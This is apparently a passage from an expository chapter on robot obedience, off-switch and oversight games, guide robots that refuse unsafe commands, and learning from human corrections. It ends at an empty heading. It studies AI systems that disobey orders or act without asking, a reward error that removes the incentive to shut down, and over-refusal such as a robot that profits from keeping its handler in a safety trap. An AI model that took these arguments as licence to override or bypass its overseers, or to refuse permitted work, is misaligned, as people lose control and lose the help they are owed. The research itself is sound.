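The basic simulations used random numbers for the weights and features, with ten features, ten possible actions and β set to 2. Over 100 steps, the robot gained more than an obedient one and obeyed less and less. The possible gain was larger with a more error-prone human, but the robot took longer to reach it because such a person's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

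### The benefit of the doubt

A new robot has seen few orders, so its designers may want it to obey at first. Whether it does depends partly on how it estimates the weights. One method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior belief. If some weights make the first ordered action the best one, the method picks such weights after that order, and the robot obeys. A robot that starts with a strong prior may disobey even the first order. Milli and colleagues prove that no robot that infers weights in this framework is more obedient to the first order than one that uses maximum likelihood.

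Maximum likelihood is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of human reliability. The probability of an order depends only on θ divided by β, so doubling β doubles all the estimated weights without changing their proportions, and the robot ranks the actions as before. For the optimal robot, β also determines how much weight an order gets relative to the robot's prior, so a wrong value can change what the robot does.

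### A feature that the robot lacks

Inferring what the human wants is guaranteed to beat obeying orders only if the robot knows every feature the human cares about. Suppose a robot can measure only travel time and can choose between routes of 10, 14 and 20 minutes. The farmer orders the 14-minute route because the shortest one crosses the hay. The robot will choose the 10-minute route if it thinks the farmer wants to save time, or the 20-minute route if it thinks the farmer wants to spend time. No preference about time alone makes the 14-minute route best, so the robot disobeys, even the first time.

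Milli and colleagues tested this by giving the robot a model with between 1 and 20 features when the true reward had 10. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and could serve the human worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than with the correct model, and still served the human better than blind obedience would have. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an odd order, so it is slower to treat the order as a mistake. With enough orders, it can learn that the irrelevant features have zero weight, but it can never learn the weight of a feature missing from its model.

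The same fault distorts the off-switch calculation. A robot that measures only whether it gets stuck would estimate p from its crossing record alone. If the record puts p at 0.98, the robot should override any farmer who errs more than about 3 per cent of the time. With the hay included at 75 per cent, that threshold was a third. The missing feature makes the robot overconfident and therefore disobedient, even though everything it recorded about the grass is true. The walking controller without a contact cost in its map had a real gap of this kind, since it couldn't distinguish a forbidden stone from a permitted one.

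*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses examples in the same supervision model to show that programming errors in the reward function can remove a robot's incentive to follow even a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the whole model of human preferences being right. This seems sensible for a farm robot too, since its stop button should work regardless of what the robot estimates the farmer wants.

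### Obeying first as a test

The 14-minute route suggests how a robot could notice that it is missing features. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should follow almost any first order if its features are adequate. If it often can't make sense of a single order considered alone, its list of features is probably too short.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys its first B orders without question. For each one, it also works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever seen. It then calculates the share that it would have followed:

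Õ₁ = (1/B) Σ_i 1{best action under θ̂(o_i) = o_i},

where θ̂(o_i) is the estimate from order i alone and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the share is below 1 − ε, for some small ε that the designer picks, the robot goes on obeying every order. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. With ten initial orders, robots that lacked features did better with the test than without it, and robots with enough features did just as well as before.

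The test works only when the robot has a wide choice of actions. If the farmer's robot can choose only between the grass and the gravel, a preference about time can explain either order, so the robot would pass even though it knows nothing about the hay. The simulations have the same problem. With nine features and ten randomly generated actions, each action is the best one for some set of weights, so a robot missing one of the ten true features would pass every time. Missing a feature may do little harm when all the features matter about equally, as they did in the simulations, but it could do a lot when the missing feature is the reason for the order.

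Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the robot understands what people want, while failing it is stronger evidence that it doesn't. A robot that fails keeps obeying, which is safe in most settings.

### Corrections that the robot can't explain

Roboticists have applied a similar idea to physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot away from its planned path. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot estimates how well the features it knows about explain a push, and learns less from pushes they explain poorly. This greatly reduced unintended learning when the push was unrelated to those features, and did no harm when it was relevant.

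A robot can obey a correction while learning little from it. If the farmer shoves the robot off the hay, the robot can stay off without concluding that the farmer likes long routes. The farmer then gets what they asked for, and the robot keeps a bad explanation out of its model.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations and describes the method's main weakness. A robot that lacks a feature can still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and it then mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight human error. This is especially likely with a flexible model, because some set of preferences will fit almost any behaviour. The advice to give robots more features therefore needs qualifying, since extra features make a robot more obedient but can also hide the fact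 that the important one is missing.

A robot could instead ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that people treat the things they care about consistently, so if a feature varies widely between demonstrations, they may not have demonstrated it properly. The robot names these features in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that cover them. This recovered people's preferences significantly better than asking random questions did. But the robot has to measure a feature to see that it varies, so the method can clear up doubts about hay only if the robot can already recognize hay.

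### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

So far the human has known whether the action is good but has made mistakes. The farmer who thinks the robot will get stuck may instead reason perfectly but lack a fact. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The human is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the AI, but each sees only part of the situation.

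In their main example, an AI assistant helps a person delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to suit the older or the newer version, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

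| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval. A person on version 1.0 faces an average of (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 and refuses. A person on version 2.0 faces an average of (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and approves. Each version is equally likely, so the pair earns an average of 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. A person who is asked can then infer that the code is modern, and can refuse if the version is 1.0 and approve if it is 2.0. The four outcomes are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. This is the best the pair can do without talking, so in optimal play the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person.

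The assistant does so because a mistake with legacy code carries a penalty of only 1, while asking every time would lead a person on version 1.0 to refuse code that works. The same problem can arise between the robot and the farmer. If the farmer blocks every crossing because they expect the robot to get stuck, the robot learns nothing about today's hay from the veto.

Garber and colleagues also identify two cases where one side can safely make the whole decision. The AI can always defer without losing anything if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to what it knows. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, which is why deference looked so easy there. In a related result, *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions for an agent that infers preferences to shut down when it should, and one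 of them is that the agent knows what the human has observed.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can have the odd effect of making the assistant ask them less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always waits. When the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the pair can now avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, which is possible only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

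A higher payoff isn't necessarily what people want overall. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may leave out some of the human's preferences, and a person could well care about being asked. Their model also attaches no penalty to asking and ends after one decision.

### What communication changes

In the file example, the assistant can remove the conflict by saying "legacy" or "modern" before it waits. The person can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, which raises the average payoff to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The person could equally well state the version number and let the assistant decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. If the human can communicate everything they have observed, there is an optimal plan in which the AI never defers.

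The mathematics therefore doesn't determine who should decide when the human and the AI can communicate freely. Designers can give the human the final decision without losing anything, provided that the human receives and understands the AI's evidence. For the farmer, that evidence would be the record of sixty crossings.

Limited communication is less reliable at making the AI defer. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one more possible message changes its best behaviour from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The extra message never lowers the expected payoff, but the best way to use it may involve acting alone. A warning light that can show only "problem" or "no problem" might therefore help a robot and its human succeed without making the robot more deferential.

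*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds messages to a version of this game and secures deference by giving the AI a small set of separate utilities, rather than relying on one shared payoff to produce it. A designer who wants the robot to stop when told can make stopping a goal in itself.

### Asking again and again

Real supervisors also have limited time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch problem to many steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human independently chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can change the action only if the agent has asked.

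Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting more independently can't harm the human by doing so. The main condition is that the two sides' incentives form a Markov potential game, in which whenever either side gains by changing its own behaviour, one shared quantity rises by the same amount. Asking must also be a burden to the agent. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, so the theorem gives no assurance about an agent whose incentives nobody has designed to meet them.

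In a simulated grid, an agent's fixed policy led it through lava that the experimenters had added after training. The human player didn't know the agent's goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and act without asking elsewhere, while the human learned to check only near the lava. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava. A supervisor who recognizes the danger can therefore be worth asking even if they know less than the agent about the task. In a second test, two language models playing the agent and the human learned a similar division of labour on office-style tasks with risky steps, and safety violations fell.

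*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines a penalty for asking questions with private knowledge held by both the robot and the human. For example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. But the robot doesn't know how much the operator values safety over speed.

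For this operator, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so the grasp seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If the operator treats the robot's question as routine, they will approve. The robot can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack probably falls.

The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the question that the grasp is worth −840, and stops it. The robot should ask if the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous grasp is above 100 / 840, or about 12 per cent, regardless of the operator's initial estimate of the hazard.

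The model is artificial in that the robot can only act or ask. It can't cancel a grasp it knows is dangerous, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game could switch itself off. An actual warehouse robot should probably stop first and explain afterwards. But the example shows that a failure can occur even when the robot and the operator want the same thing and the robot has the crucial fact.

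Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents that the robot's fast grasps are dangerous, but the accidents have to happen first. The robot can also ask before a hazardous grasp even though it expects the operator to approve this time, because the question will make the operator more careful in the next round. Tong shows that if the robot puts enough weight on later rounds, this is better than never asking. Asking works only while the questions remain informative. If the robot asks before every grasp, the operator's estimate of the hazard stays at 30 per cent and the dangerous grasp still looks worth +49.

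## Guide robots and the refusal of unsafe commands

The warehouse robot could only grasp the item or ask the operator, but a guide dog can refuse a command. If a blind handler at a kerb says "go" while a car is coming, a trained dog stays where it is. The handler wants to cross unhurt and believes the road is clear. By refusing, the dog lets the handler know that it isn't clear and still serves their wish to cross safely. Refusing a command because carrying it out would harm the person who gave it is called *intelligent disobedience*.

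The dog has the better evidence because it can see the car. But unlike the robot in the tall grass, it can't learn by trying the action and recording the result, so it has to recognize the danger before anyone steps off the kerb.

### How handlers and dogs divide the work

*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) uses earlier research and interviews with guide dog users to describe how handlers and dogs work together. The handler usually chooses the direction, while the dog follows the path and avoids collisions. The dog doesn't know the destination unless the team often walks the same route. A guide also has to make up for the handler's mistakes. If the handler orders a turn too early in a corridor, the guide should take the next available turn, or stop if there isn't one.

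The handler decides when to cross a road, and the guide can only veto that decision. Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 guide dog handlers and nine trainers, among others, for *GuideNav*. They conclude that a guide robot should stop within one stride of the kerb, so that the traveller can feel the edge with a foot and choose when to go.

Mirsky (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that dogs learn to use this veto in training programmes that emphasize detecting hazards and making decisions. Handlers continue the training by rewarding good guiding, and Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) describe in *See Spot Guide* how they observed an experienced handler doing this with her young dog. Trainers also test dogs on a standard course, where one trainer walks blindfolded and another evaluates the team. The dog also has to be reliably obedient, because a handler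 couldn't recognize a refusal as a warning if the dog often ignored commands.

### What guide robots can do so far

Kim and colleagues gave a four-legged robot a rigid harness and a safety check called action shielding. Before each step, the software predicts where the robot and the handler would be after each possible move. It then uses a laser scanner to check that the space is free and rules out moves that would cause a collision. In simulation with ideal sensors, the share of runs without a collision rose from 32 to 96 per cent. With noisy sensors it rose from 52 to 84 per cent at best, and one version of the shielded robot had slightly more collisions per run than the unshielded robot. The check covers only the next step, so it wouldn't detect a car still 20 metres away.

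Hata and colleagues tested Spot, the robot from the terrain-ranking trials, with 20 sighted people and one blind person who handles a guide dog and had helped design the system. Everyone completed a planned indoor route, but the team concluded that neither Spot nor any other robot used in this research could recognize and respond to unforeseen dangers as a guide dog does.

Hwang and colleagues built a robot that repeats routes a person has taught it by remote control. It guided three blind or low-vision handlers and a blindfolded trainer over 4.9 kilometres in total, with six interventions and one collision. It had no separate system for planning detours, and people sometimes had to help it around unexpected obstacles. Because it followed a fixed route after a single start command, the handlers gave it hardly any orders it could have refused.

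*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer robot that takes commands during the walk, through handle buttons for pausing, changing speed and requesting a turn at the next opportunity. A safety filter overrides the robot's other software, slowing the robot near an obstacle and stopping it if it gets too close. In tests around a rubbish bin, a simpler planner led the handler into the bin in all three runs. Milo's learned policy, which takes the handler's position into account, kept the handler clear of the bin in all three of its runs, although the robot touched a planter in two of them. Milo can't cross streets, and its developers list vehicle detection as future work.

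A guide robot's own success can also be misleading, because the handler has a different body. A robot can walk easily under a bent branch that hits the handler in the face. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a view from the user's height to the robot's ground-level sensors. In a test with blindfolded sighted people, this significantly reduced collisions. Without that view, a robot could record a hundred clear passages along a path that is unsafe for its handler.

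Existing guide robots still don't fully address busy road crossings or open subway platforms, according to *GuideTWSI* (2026). They can stop for nearby obstacles, but refusing an unsafe command to cross a road is still mostly theoretical.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler as a leader and the guide as a follower. The leader first proposes an action. The follower either obeys, which carries out the action, or disobeys, which leaves everything as it was. The guide can therefore veto the human's action, reversing the roles in the off-switch game, where the human could veto the robot's.

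Each action either reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader recognizes actions that reach the goal but can't distinguish harmful actions from the remaining harmless ones. The payoffs below give the leader's first and the follower's second:

| Proposed action | Follower obeys | Follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
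| Harms the leader | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

In a one-step game, the follower does best by refusing harmful proposals and obeying all others. The leader should propose an action that reaches the goal if there is one. Otherwise the leader gets 0 from every proposal, because the follower refuses the harmful ones.

For longer games, Hornig and Mirsky reason backwards from the goal and conclude that if the goal is reachable, optimal play gets the leader there in a finite number of steps. This is the safe-path condition. If there is no safe path, the pair is in a *safety trap*, a set of states where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set, so the leader stays safe but never arrives.

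### A trench and a footbridge

Suppose a handler wants to reach a shop on the other side of an open trench. "Forward" leads into the trench and "left" leads to a footbridge. From the footbridge, "straight on" reaches the shop. The handler knows that neither "forward" nor "left" reaches the shop directly, but doesn't know which one is dangerous.

If the handler says "forward", the guide refuses, so the handler gets 0, the guide gets 1, and they stay beside the trench. If the handler then says "left", the guide obeys and both get 0. At the footbridge the handler says "straight on", the guide obeys, and the handler gets 1. The handler needed no information about the trench except the refusal, and the guide didn't need to know about the shop. If workers close the footbridge and there is no other way across, the same rules keep the handler safe but never get them across.

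If the follower is a learning robot, these payoffs can reward it for keeping the handler beside the trench. Suppose there are four possible orders there, three of them harmful, and the handler keeps choosing at random. A robot that refuses every order earns 1 point three times out of four and loses 1 point the fourth time, so it averages half a point per order for as long as the game lasts. A robot that obeys "left" earns about 3 points in total before the pair moves on, so refusing everything earns more in a long game.

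Hornig and Mirsky recognize that the robot prefers a safety trap, but argue that a handler who keeps heading for the goal can prevent one. A handler who remembers which orders the robot refused would also soon stop giving them. A simpler remedy is to give the robot 0 points for a justified refusal. It would still lose points for allowing harm or blocking a harmless order, but it would gain nothing from danger.

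The game also leaves out part of the guide dog case. A handler who says "go" in front of a car mistakes a harmful action for one that reaches the goal. The game's leader can never make this mistake, because it always recognizes an action that reaches the goal.

Hornig and Mirsky also assume an unchanging environment, in which an action that is harmful now will still be harmful in a minute. This is true of a trench but not of traffic, where a real guide has to refuse "go", keep watching, and obey the same command once the car has passed. They acknowledge this limit, and also that a real AI system could mistakenly obey a harmful command.

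### Reasons for refusing

Danger to the user is only one reason for a robot to refuse. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, sort the possible reasons and propose when a user should be able to override each of them:

| Reason | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't do it | Making a sandwich in a house with no food | No |
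| Unsafe for the user | Crossing while a driver runs a red light | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Endangering nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the robot | Driving a taxi off-road and damaging it | In an emergency |
| Wrong (unethical, antisocial or illegal) | Sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Not its task, or not a priority | Cleaning a spill assigned to another robot | In an emergency |

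The robot's own experience is useful evidence that it can't do something, and sometimes that an action is unsafe, but not that the action is wrong or that it is another robot's task.

An agent's experience of how people have performed can also justify a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has had too many accidents after people took the wheel at night, and so refuses to let them drive at night. Such a record would need careful checking, because if people mostly took over when the car was already in trouble, the accidents wouldn't show that they drove worse than the software.

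Mirsky describes five steps that could lead an agent from a command to a refusal. A guide robot at the kerb would start from the standing goal of keeping its handler safe and interpret "go" as an order to move forward. It would then infer that the handler plans to cross there immediately, and check that plan against the order and the standing goal. If it found a conflict, it could suggest another plan, ask a question or refuse. The robot needs to infer the plan because "go" might mean only that the handler wants to move closer to the edge, which could be safe.

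### The right to override a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that responsible refusal requires a chain of command that lets the user override the robot's objection, at least in some cases. The override guards against a robot that is confident but wrong. The robot has to give its reasons, and the user has to show authority and accept liability.

The paper is inconsistent about the guide robot, however. Its discussion of examples says that the user shouldn't be able to force the robot into the road, because this would lead directly to serious harm, but its table of reasons allows users to override a refusal that protects only them. Each position suits a different situation. When a car is two seconds away, there is no time to discuss liability, and the handler almost certainly gave the command without knowing about the car. If the robot has explained that it detects a stationary van and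 the handler can hear that the engine is off, the handler may have better evidence than the robot and should be able to insist.

Two other entries in the table are hard to accept as they stand. A user who accepts liability could apparently order the robot to send phishing emails, although the victims haven't agreed to anything. For a similar reason, Slavkovik and colleagues themselves rule out overrides that endanger nearby workers. The ban on overriding "can't" assumes the robot is right about its abilities, yet the kitchen robot's feasibility scores were sometimes wrong. If a robot wrongly rates tall grass as impassable, the farmer should be able to tell it to try if getting stuck would do little harm.

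Mirsky argues that human designers should keep ultimate control over an agent's actions, for example by setting the thresholds at which a surgical robot may act by itself. Mirsky also recommends starting with fully cooperative settings and clear limits on what the agent may do. But designers can't anticipate every street, and they aren't present when the robot refuses a command. Even when they control the general rules, the handler still needs to be able to challenge a particular decision.

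### Instructions that a robot should question

Current robot planners rarely refuse when they should. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions paired with 1,250 images from robotics datasets. Each instruction had a flaw that called for the model to abstain by expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification. Some referred to missing objects or were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Others were ambiguous, contradictory or dependent on the user's taste, such as a request for "my favorite drink".

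One model described each image, fixed rules then identified possible flaws, and templates turned those flaws into instructions. Another model judged whether each answer was an abstention, and it agreed with human judgement on 97.5 per cent of a sample of 200 answers.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent, and the lowest score was 9.2 per cent. On average, the models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6 per cent where several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 most often erred by picking one plausible object without asking. Giving models in the same family as GPT-5.4 more time to reason made them abstain less often, perhaps because they found more ways to work around the flaw in the instruction.

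In a test on 1,000 tasks, Yeke and colleagues told the models that abstaining was acceptable and gave them examples. This raised the rate from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, and from 15.4 to 88.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low initial scores therefore seem to reflect a tendency to act by default more than an inability to notice the flaws.

But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The improved scores don't show how often the same prompts would make a robot refuse a good request. Some of the expected abstentions would also annoy people, since someone who asks for "the wooden block" when there are three may be happy with any of them. The benchmark leaves out harmful instructions, so it tests whether a model notices a faulty request rather than whether it would keep a handler out of traffic.

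### Robots that move without an instruction

A planner's refusal is useful only if the software that moves the robot can also keep it still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested each of six vision-language-action models from the same 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. The arm counted as holding still only if it moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task.

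With no instruction, all six models moved in every run. Five of them completed one of the kitchen tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of runs, while the sixth rarely completed any. Two of the models also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". They moved in all 400 runs and completed some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of them.

The models had learned from demonstrations in which every instruction led to an action, so they had no examples of waiting. Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to add a sentence to the instruction. The second was a gate that compared the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they nearly matched. The third was to train one of the models to stay still when the text contained no task.

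| Remedy | Held still when given no task | Effect on valid instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "if no task is given do not move" | 0% | Success fell in five of six models, in one from 75.5% to 1.0% |
| Gate | 96–100% in five models, 66–100% in the sixth | Wrongly held still on 0–5% in five models, 22% in the sixth |
| Extra training, three versions | 1–100%, depending on the version and the text | Success stayed about the same |

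All three versions with extra training avoided completing a task when they weren't given one, but the arm often drifted. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the arm moved every time and completed a different task in 66 to 70 per cent of runs. The versions had learned to recognize text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to recognize when an instruction can't be carried out.

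The tests cover one simulated kitchen and no dangerous tasks, so they don't measure the risk of injury. They show that the ability to refuse has to be built in. A guide robot with such a policy would need separate software to stop it, and that software would need information about the traffic as well as the command.

### Stopping or following another plan

A guide that refuses to cross needs to know only that crossing is dangerous. To choose another route, it would also need to know where the handler is going and which detours are acceptable. Stopping is also usually easier to reverse. If the guide was wrong to stop at the kerb, the handler can repeat the command a few seconds later, whereas a handler who has been led down a side street may no longer know where they are.

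Mirsky places a guide dog's refusal to cross at a lower level of autonomy than pulling its handler around an obstacle, which briefly gives the dog control of the team's path. Such a detour is easier to justify when it is short and the handler can feel it through the harness. A robot that changed the handler's destination without telling them would take much more control.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. Suppose the handler is already in the road, 4 metres from the far kerb, and a car will reach them in four seconds. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, they need just under three seconds to get clear. Stopping would leave them in front of the car. The robot should refuse to start from the kerb, but once the pair are in the road, it should usually help the handler finish crossing unless the way ahead is blocked.

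A sudden stop can also unbalance the person holding the handle. Hwang and colleagues say that a guide robot must be heavy and stable enough to halt an adult safely in an emergency. A trainer who tested their robot noted that a handler can feel a dog slow down through the harness, whereas the robot gave fewer such cues. To refuse a command safely, a robot therefore needs a rule for when to stop and a way to warn the handler, either through the handle or by voice.

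### The cost of false refusals

Every unnecessary refusal reduces the independence the guide is supposed to provide. A blind handler who can't find out why the robot has stopped may have to ask a stranger for help. For example, Hata and colleagues note that guide dogs can push through a crowd when told to, but Spot's obstacle avoidance makes it stop to avoid hurting anyone, so it doesn't carry out the task. Golemo and colleagues similarly found Milo overly cautious around pedestrians in crowded places.

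False refusals can outnumber justified ones even when the robot is fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 "go" commands are unsafe and that the robot correctly refuses all 10. If it also refuses 5 per cent of the 990 safe commands, it makes about 50 false refusals, so five out of six refusals are wrong. At 22 per cent, the worst false-hold rate in Jang and colleagues' gate tests, it would make about 218. A handler who gets this many false refusals has good reason to override them, and may then override a correct one.

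The robot should still accept 50 short delays to keep the handler from walking in front of a car, but each false refusal should be brief and easy to understand. The robot could say "car from the left", which the handler can check by listening, and then keep checking the road instead of waiting for another command. The blind participants in *Beyond Omakase* (2025) described a similar division of work, in which the robot provides information and the user keeps control. One suggested asking the robot which route was more open and then using the answer to direct a detour.

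Guide robots could also learn from their refusals without putting anyone at risk. Unlike a robot that always stays out of tall grass, one that waits at a kerb can often see whether it was right. After refusing to cross, it can watch whether a vehicle passes through the space where the handler would have been. If this rarely happens, its threshold for refusing is probably too cautious.

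## Robots trained on their own attempts and on human corrections

A person supervising a robot can correct it by taking control of its arms and showing it what it should have done. The robot's developers then have two kinds of evidence about the same task: the results of the robot's own attempts and the person's corrections. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method for training on both. It used RECAP to train π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. RECAP judges most actions by their results, including some that a person performed, but it treats every correction as good.

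### The training loop

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's summary for general readers, explains why demonstrations alone aren't enough. A robot that copies people makes small mistakes, which put it in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes bigger mistakes. To learn how to recover, it needs data from its own mistakes.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, they then followed these steps:

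1. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempted the task. During some attempts, an expert watched and took over by remote control when it made a mistake.
3. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The team trained a value function on all the data so far to predict how long the robot would take to finish.
5. Software used these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected.
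6. The team trained the policy on good and bad actions alike, with the mark as an extra line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

When the robot works by itself, the software always gives it the positive line, so it tends to produce the kind of action that had this line in training. The team can repeat steps 2 to 6, restarting from the pre-trained model each time so that the policy doesn't drift.

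The 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* gives a different account, in which a vision-language model judges success and the team discards failed attempts. In Amin and colleagues' paper, people judge success and the failures stay in the training data.

### Better or worse than expected

The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. If success is certain, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is

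A_t = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t),

where o_t is what the robot observes at step t. During practice N is 50, which is one second at the robot's control rate. The action gets the positive label if A_t is above a threshold ε.

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts that it needs another 90 seconds. The robot grasps both corners cleanly, and one second later the value function predicts 84 more seconds. In seconds, the advantage is −1 − 84 + 90 = 5, so the robot is 5 seconds ahead of the earlier prediction. The table compares this case with three others, using an invented threshold of 2 seconds.

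| What happens in the next second | Expected time left afterwards | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot grasps both corners cleanly | 84 s | +5 | Positive |
| Robot works at the expected pace | 89 s | 0 | Negative |
| Robot drops a corner | 97 s | −8 | Negative |
| Person takes over and starts to flatten the shirt again | 93 s | −4 | Positive, because it is a correction |

A negative label doesn't always mean that an action was harmful. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's new attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, they set it so that only about 10 per cent did, because the demonstrations had produced a robot that was reliable but slow. At that stricter threshold, even the clean grasp might count as negative.

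The value function can also trace a failure to an earlier mistake. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket for the ground coffee) at the wrong angle, it may not struggle until it tries to insert the portafilter. A good value function lowers its prediction at the moment of the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

### Where people and results have the last word

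| Data or decision | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in pre-training | Results, with about 30 per cent positive |
| Demonstrations in the first fine-tuning for a task | Always positive |
| The robot's own actions | Results |
| Human corrections | Always positive |
| Success or failure of an attempt | Human raters |

In pre-training, results can override the demonstrator's choices. If the value function predicts that a task will take another 100 seconds and the demonstrator takes 130, the demonstrator's action gets a negative label. About 70 per cent of the demonstration data falls below the threshold for a positive label. In the first fine-tuning for a task, the team marked all demonstrations as positive because this worked slightly better. The demonstrations stay in the training set for later rounds, when the team apparently labels them by their results again, following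 the paper's general rule.

RECAP mostly separates what people want from predictions about how to achieve it. Raters' success labels express what people want, and the value function estimates which actions achieve it. With comparison labels, by contrast, a labeller's mistaken prediction can become part of the reward. Human corrections are an exception in RECAP, because a person may take over because they want something different, because they predict the robot will fail, or both, and the correction gets the same positive label in each case.

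### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The team tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. They measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, which rises if the robot gets faster or fails less often.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up about 50% |
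| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled, after a drop in the first round |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled |

The final model failed roughly half as often on varied laundry and espresso as the same model had after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before practice. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except varied laundry, and it outperformed earlier models that had learned only by imitation. In longer runs, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

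On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues also tried two other ways of learning from the same data. Advantage-weighted regression copies good actions and largely ignores bad ones, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusts the policy in small steps. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP. This supports labeling bad actions and keeping them in the training data, at least for this task.

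The results don't show how much of the improvement came from corrections. The largest gains were on varied laundry and espresso, where the robot learned from both corrections and its own attempts. The clearest evidence for experience alone comes from T-shirts and shorts, where the team used no corrections, partly because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert and people found it hard to correct. Human corrections may therefore be most useful early on, when the robot's mistakes are obvious.

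### What the rule about corrections assumes

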